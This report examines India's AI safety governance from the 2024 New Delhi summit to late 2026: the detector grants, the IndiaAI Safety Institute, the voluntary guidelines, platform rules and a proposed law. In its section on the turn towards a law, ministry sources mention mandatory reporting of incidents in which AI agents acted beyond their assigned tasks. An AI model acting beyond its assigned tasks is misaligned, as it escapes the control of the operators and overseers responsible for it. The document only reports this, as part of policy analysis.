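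Even if the 90% figure is true, the detector could disappoint in use. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 videos, 20 of them deepfakes, with a detector that is right 90% of the time on both real and fake videos. It would catch 18 of the fakes but also flag 98 of the 980 real videos, so only 18 of the 116 flagged videos, or 16%, would be fake. A platform that removed every flagged video would mostly remove genuine ones. The detector could still help human checkers decide what to look at first.

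The government's announcements cite no papers, code or test results from any of the 13 projects. Some may exist, since academics often publish without a press release. The stress-testing call requires grantees to report to IndiaAI at least every six months but does not require them to publish. If the earlier grants have similar terms, that may partly explain the lack of cited results, and the ministry may know much more about the projects than the public does.

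Official accounts have also been out of date. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported eight projects underway and described others, including some on deepfake detection, as still under evaluation, even though the government had announced three deepfake grants five months earlier.

### Summit speakers among the winners

Several organisations with speakers at the summit later won grants in the second round. One was Aneja's Digital Futures Lab, whose partner is Karya, a company that pays people on low incomes to produce data for AI. Karya's chief executive, Manu Chopra, told another session that such communities were "excellent builders and beneficiaries of AI", according to GPAI. IIT Madras, where Ravindran works, shares the Saakshya grant. The announcement doesn't name researchers, so he may not be involved.

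The government consulted and funded some of the same people, but this overlap does not show that speaking at the summit helped anyone win funding. The organisers had invited dozens of speakers from India's leading universities, companies and research groups, and a fair competition would probably have picked some of these organisations. Aneja had called for more gender diversity in AI and Chopra had talked about data work. Their organisations now study gender bias and "fair data work", but they would probably have applied on these subjects anyway.

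Neither the announcement nor GPAI's report contains a record that the two groups formed their partnership at the summit, or that the selection committee relied on what it had heard there. Either would be stronger evidence of the summit's influence.

### Where the idea of an Institute came from

The idea of a national AI safety institute came from Britain. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government launched an institute to coordinate research and test the most capable AI models. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union followed. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their institutes in a network. India had signed the Bletchley declaration and joined a ministerial statement in Seoul, but was not among the ten.

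On 28 June 2024, five days before the New Delhi summit, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), both at the think tank Carnegie India, published *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, which traced this history and urged the Indian government to start a dialogue about an institute of its own. They argued that an institute could support the tools already planned under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar and keep India involved in international talks. They also thought companies would welcome it, because national testing capacity might prevent burdensome regulation.

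Amlan Mohanty moderated the summit's session on computing infrastructure, but GPAI's summary of his remarks does not mention the proposal. The only recorded reference to a safety institute came from his colleague Rudra Chaudhuri, then Carnegie India's director. In the session on global collaboration, Chaudhuri disputed that the world had already settled its agenda for AI, and said countries could shape it together "using processes like the Safety Institute as a model". He was talking about how countries set priorities, and GPAI does not report that he or anyone else proposed an institute for India.

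Two months after the July summit, India was still debating whether to create an AI safety institute. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) reported that supporters thought an institute could give the government technical expertise it lacked and bring poorer countries' concerns into global standards. Sceptics in industry and government feared another bureaucracy, or suspected that India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri suggested giving it a physical base at a leading university or a similar hub, connecting it to existing groups and keeping it separate from regulation. He discussed Bletchley, Seoul and GPAI's 2023 declaration but not the IndiaAI summit.

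The government then consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's framework, scope and operating model. It told Parliament about the consultation on 20 December 2024, after the opposition member Derek O'Brien asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and how the government would choose its members. MeitY answered neither question directly, and its reply does not mention the summit. The omission is significant because the ministry listed the summit among its efforts on AI in another answer that month. The Bletchley and Seoul summits are therefore a better explanation for the institute than the New Delhi summit, although people who met in New Delhi may well have discussed it privately.

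### The design of the Institute

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, alongside new computing capacity and a call for Indian foundation models. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The design resembles Chaudhuri's proposal, but it also suits the pillar's small budget. Britain's institute can test models itself, while Singapore's builds on an existing university centre, much as India's builds on an existing institution.

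IndiaAI invited partners to apply from 9 May 2025 and extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. It gave the Institute four tasks:

- develop Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks;
- write frameworks, guidelines and protocols for governing AI in India;
- train people and raise awareness;
- prepare India for the next generation of AI systems.

Each partner must set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the Institute allocates work among these cells according to their expertise. This arrangement is cheap and could involve specialists in many Indian languages without moving them to Delhi. But unless the Institute's hub sets common methods, two cells could test the same model and reach different conclusions. Companies may also become partners, so the hub would need to stop a cell from assessing its own employer's products or those of a competitor. The call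 invites joint applications with clear roles, but its summary has no rule about such conflicts of interest.

### What the Institute had done by late 2026

On 1 October 2026, twenty months after the announcement, the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Its summary defines such institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring that risk.

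Six days later, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had yet to produce "a single AI safety benchmark", as reported in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a scoring method, used to compare models. Vatsa's claim may be too sweeping, because it depends on which tests count as safety tests, and Digital Futures Lab and Karya are working on a benchmark for gender bias. But his criticism is worth taking seriously because benchmarks belong to the first of the Institute's four tasks, and his own university holds two of the government's grants.

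The government's account is more positive but vague. IndiaAI wrote in May 2025 that the Institute "has been established". In March 2026 New India Samachar reported that the Institute was working to build safety, security and trust, with participants connected through a hub-and-spoke model. Neither names a director, any staff, a model the Institute has tested or a report it has published. Vaishnaw did credit people "at the AI safety Institute" when he praised IIT Jodhpur's deepfake detector. Under the hub-and-spoke model, a grantee's work can count as the Institute's, so it is hard to find anything the Institute has achieved beyond the grants.

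Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said at the same event as Vatsa that 13 projects were in place and that the mission intended to add more once the Institute was formally constituted. Most likely, the Institute existed as a programme of grants and partnerships but was not yet a fully constituted organisation. That would explain why officials called it established while a newspaper was urging India to get one.

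People who work with AI in India described the same gap. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, said the ability to test AI systems independently was needed more urgently than another set of principles. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured wanted tests that reflect Indian languages, accents, castes and religions. He is a testing specialist and might gain business from this, but speakers at the summit had made much the same case about language and culture.

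The most telling criticism came from Ravindran, whose centre at IIT Madras had hosted an official event for the government's next AI summit (CeRAI, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, 2025). In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) called India's governance guidelines thoughtful but wrote that the country still needed experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Short grants to university researchers do not provide such experts, because those researchers also have to teach and publish.

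## Has India kept to voluntary AI governance since the summit?

India has mostly kept to voluntary AI governance, but the government's position changed in 2026. The country had no dedicated AI law as of 6 December 2026, and its main AI policy, a set of guidelines MeitY released in November 2025, is voluntary. But online platforms have had binding duties on AI-generated content since February 2026. The minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told reporters at the summit that legal action should wait, but by June 2026 he was calling for a new law.

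| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The government tells Parliament it is not considering an AI law | None |
| March 2024 | An advisory tells companies to get permission before deploying certain models | Issued as compulsory, then withdrawn and replaced |
| July 2024 | Vaishnaw says at the summit that a law needs political consensus | None |
| November 2025 | MeitY releases the India AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary |
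| February 2026 | MeitY amends the IT rules to cover AI-generated content | Binding on platforms |
| October 2026 | Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper on regulating AI | None, and overdue by December |

### Policy before the summit

The government's position was already inconsistent in 2023. It told Parliament in April that it was not considering a law on AI, but around the same time MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, attribute this to disagreements inside the government. They drew on 17 anonymous interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and on other discussions over several months.

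MeitY reportedly favoured a "light touch approach", but some officials wanted it to do more. One who helped to frame AI policy said the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. A member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention".

The side favouring stricter rules briefly prevailed in March 2024, when the government issued an advisory, effective immediately, that required companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India. Companies were also told to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. After sharp criticism, the government replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and was still in force that November.

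The first advisory is the closest India has come to approving AI models before release. It would have been hard to operate because the government had no institute to test models, so officials would have had little basis for approving or rejecting them. An unnamed official told Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory came about through another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. That may be true, but the official may also have wanted to shift blame for an unpopular order.

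### Vaishnaw's conditions for a law

On the summit's first day, reporters asked Vaishnaw when India would regulate AI. He said that discussions were under way, that a law required political consensus, and that all sections of society had to understand AI's threats and potential. "Only then should we approach legal action," he said, according to Outlook Business' *Discussions Around AI Regulations Ongoing; Political Consensus Required*.

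This put off a law without ruling one out. In the safety session, Deepak Goel of Vaishnaw's ministry came close to claiming that existing law was enough, but Vaishnaw himself did not. He set two conditions for a new law but gave no date and no way of telling when India had met them. Nobody could show that the whole of society understood AI, so the government could decide for itself when to legislate. The conditions also applied only to new legislation, so MeitY could still change the rules under the existing Information Technology Act, as it did in 2026.

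### The guidelines of November 2025

MeitY released the guidelines on 5 November 2025. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists Balaraman Ravindran, who had spoken on the summit's safety panel, as chair of the drafting committee. When he later called India's guidelines thoughtful, he was praising his own committee's work. Kalika Bali, Debjani Ghosh, Sharad Sharma and Amlan Mohanty, who had all taken part in the summit, were also members. The other members were mostly officials, and nobody on the list came from a consumer group or an organisation representing people AI might harm.

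The work had started with an advisory group that the government set up in 2023. A sub-committee that included Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma wrote a first draft, which MeitY published in January 2025. It received more than 2,500 submissions, and the ministry appointed the drafting committee that July to review them and write the final text.

The committee concluded that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". It preferred to have each sector's regulator, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banking, govern uses of AI, rather than regulate the underlying technology. Ravindran had recommended a similar approach at the summit, but he also wanted strict rules in some sectors. The guidelines let each regulator decide whether to write such rules.

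The committee's principle of "Innovation over Restraint", one of seven, favours responsible innovation when all other things are equal. That condition makes the principle weaker than its name suggests. If a safety test would delay a medical tool by three months but catch dangerous errors, other things are not equal, and the principle does not settle whether to require the test.

The committee did want some changes to the law. It said the government should review the law against sex selection, because an AI model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. It also wanted the Information Technology Act to state who is responsible for an AI system's output: the developer, the company that deploys it or the user. The committee doubted that safe harbour would cover many AI systems that generate or modify content themselves. More generally, it proposed grading liability by a company's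 role, the level of risk and the care the company had taken.

Most of the other recommendations rely on cooperation. Companies would publish reports on their risks, certify their own compliance and adopt codes of practice. In return they might get public recognition, technical help, or access to a "regulatory sandbox", where they could test new systems with some legal protection. A national database would collect reports of harm from AI, and companies could report their own failures without the threat of penalties. The committee expected that some voluntary measures might become compulsory as the industry matured.

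It gave three bodies the job of coordinating all this:

- The AI Governance Group, a small permanent body chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators.
- The Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief that group on new AI capabilities, risks and gaps in the law.
- The IndiaAI Safety Institute would test AI systems, draft standards and advise the other two.

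None of them would have the power to punish a company. Enforcement would stay with the existing regulators, and the committee advised them to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they were necessary. This advice is nearly the reverse of the first advisory of March 2024. The text includes some firmer recommendations, such as to "require human oversight" in sensitive sectors and to "mandate grievance redressal mechanisms", but these would bind companies only if a regulator or Parliament acted on them.

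The committee also explained the "techno-legal" approach that ministers often mention, which builds a legal requirement into software so that a system complies automatically. Its example is DEPA, a data-sharing system from Indian finance. When a customer agrees to share bank records with a lender, the agreement becomes a digital token, and the software releases the records only with that token, so the lender cannot get them without the customer's consent.

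This works well for consent, which a computer can check. Fairness is harder to build in because it has no agreed definition. The committee acknowledged that a version of DEPA for AI training could control which personal data went into a model, but could do little about the model's effects afterwards. A techno-legal system is also compulsory only if a law requires its use; otherwise, a lender can choose not to use the software.

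### Binding rules for platforms

In February 2026 MeitY amended the IT rules that set the conditions for safe harbour. Platforms now have to label AI-generated content. When a court or competent authority flags such content, platforms must remove it within three hours, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The rules in force during the 2024 summit allowed 36 hours for unlawful material. Asianet Newsable's *India's techno-legal AI regulation a global benchmark* (2026) reported that the new rules had taken effect by the end of that February's AI Impact Summit, India's next big AI conference.

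This is India's clearest departure from voluntary governance. The short deadline makes sense for a fake video of a candidate on the eve of an election, because the video could do most of its damage within a day. But it leaves a platform little time to check whether the official who flagged the video was right, and the platform risks more by keeping a fake than by deleting something genuine.

AI-generated videos are hard to label. If the person who posts one does not disclose that AI made it, the platform has to rely on detectors, which also flag genuine videos.

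Like the 2021 version, the amended rules do not cover other uses of AI, such as a bank's lending model.

### The turn towards a law

On 19 December 2025, the government was still defending the guidelines' position, telling the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law covering all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

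Six months later Vaishnaw said there was "a requirement for a new law", because the world of AI was very different from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act (exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook*). The Act's age cannot fully explain the change, since it was already 24 years old when he asked for patience at the summit. In its *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), the privacy professionals' association IAPP noted the apparent contradiction with earlier policy and suggested that the government might include the new provisions in a long-planned revision of the Act.

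On 3 July 2026, S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said that existing law, with new rules under it, had been "adequate in addressing our initial concerns", but that the technology had moved on. "We may need to make a new law," he added, without giving a timetable (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). The first steps were to be discussions with interested groups and the start of drafting, according to another of IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

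A new law would be consistent with the guidelines. The committee had rejected one only "at this stage", given its assessment of the risks, and had listed new laws among its long-term actions. But the minister was asking for a law sooner than that plan implied, seven months after the guidelines came out.

In September the ministry seemed to move in the opposite direction. Researchers at leading AI companies had warned publicly about the dangers of frontier models, the most capable ones, and some people were calling for a pause. Unnamed ministry sources told the Press Trust of India on 21 September that India had no reason to slow down, as Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports. They said India was "not at the frontier end of it" because it mostly builds applications for its own people.

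That is a fair answer to whether Indian researchers should stop work, but it has little bearing on regulation, since Indians also use foreign companies' frontier models, and an application can inherit the faults of its underlying model. The sources accepted that safety was a concern. They said companies already had to report cyber incidents, including cases of AI agents acting beyond their assigned tasks, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and content requirements for those reports. Vaishnaw had said a few days earlier that AI needed regulation to protect users.

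On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The paper would be the foundation of a techno-legal regulatory framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The New Indian Express lists deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills among the paper's intended subjects, with safety in the use of AI as the most important. Vaishnaw also said that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks, so he was not proposing to replace self-regulation altogether.

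He went further on 23 October, saying that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). By then the consultation paper was due "in coming weeks". EconoTimes noted that he did not say what had prompted the change, and he set out no draft duties for companies. At the 2024 summit he had wanted consensus and public understanding before a law, but he now considered the level of risk reason enough.

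The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December, four weeks after its deadline, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to progress in the most advanced models. This is plausible, since a paper drafted in September could have become outdated by December. But AI will keep changing, so the same reason could justify any number of further delays.

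Even if the paper came promptly, the government would still have to consider the responses, draft a bill and get it through Parliament. Even after it passed, the law might not take effect immediately. Parliament adopted India's data protection act in August 2023, but the act still lacked the rules needed to bring it into effect when the guidelines committee finished its work more than two years later.

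### The arguments over light-touch governance

Vaishnaw made the best-known case for light-touch regulation before he began to call for a law. He said that, unlike Europe, "we consciously tilt towards innovation" when it conflicts with regulation (Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*). He also argued that many countries treated safety as a legal problem and wrongly believed a law would ensure it, whereas India had chosen a techno-legal path (Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*).

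This position makes economic sense because a large company can pay lawyers to deal with a licensing system, while a start-up with ten employees may have to delay its product or give up. India has many small firms that build applications on other people's models, and one founder told Mohanty and Sahu that the country's competitive advantage lay in those applications. None of the industry representatives they interviewed supported a separate AI law.

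Critics reply that the choice between regulation and innovation is too simple. A scholar whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed called it a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies, and Urvashi Aneja had argued at the summit that rules could create markets for better products. The first advisory of March 2024 also supports the critics. India had no AI law at the time, but the government still demanded that companies seek permission for their models. A law with clear duties might have been easier for a start-up to plan around than an advisory that the government could issue without warning and then withdraw.

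Supporters of light-touch regulation also argue, as Goel did at the summit, that existing law already covers most of the harm from AI. The guidelines committee gave deepfake impersonation as an example. It made a similar claim about companies that train models on personal data without consent, but that claim was weaker because it relied on the data protection act, which was not yet in force. Krishnan's July 2026 statement suggests that the ministry now thinks the argument holds for AI's early problems but less well for the newer ones.

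The strongest argument against the policy is that it acts too late. Aneja's call for standards in advance and Ravindran's call for independent inspectors both address this problem. The guidelines encourage companies to test their models and publish the results, but require neither. A company could release the hypothetical symptom checker that fails most Gondi speakers without measuring its accuracy in Gondi. Existing law would help only patients who discovered that the checker had harmed them, and the proposed database of AI incidents would also depend on people noticing harm.

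PIB, the government's press office, acknowledged in its summary *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that it was unclear how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users.

The junior minister Jitin Prasada has said that the guidelines take a risk-based approach and do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, according to a news summary headed *India AI Governance Guidelines*. This is partly right, because the committee did call for extra safeguards in sensitive sectors such as health and finance, and a regulator with the legal power could impose them now. But the guidelines alone cannot forbid anything. Where no regulator has acted, a company can deploy a high-risk system as long as it breaks no existing law.

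A more practical defence is that India lacks the people to enforce a testing law. If Parliament required tests before the IndiaAI Safety Institute was fully constituted, companies might wait months for approval or produce paperwork that nobody was qualified to check. That is a good reason to start with a few high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, while training testers, but a weaker reason to have no testing duty at all. Without a legal duty, an Indian tester can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

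Press reports of what Vaishnaw wants in the consultation paper do not mention compulsory testing or bias, although "safety" could include both. A law limited to deepfakes and cyber-attacks would add to what is already the strongest part of Indian law.
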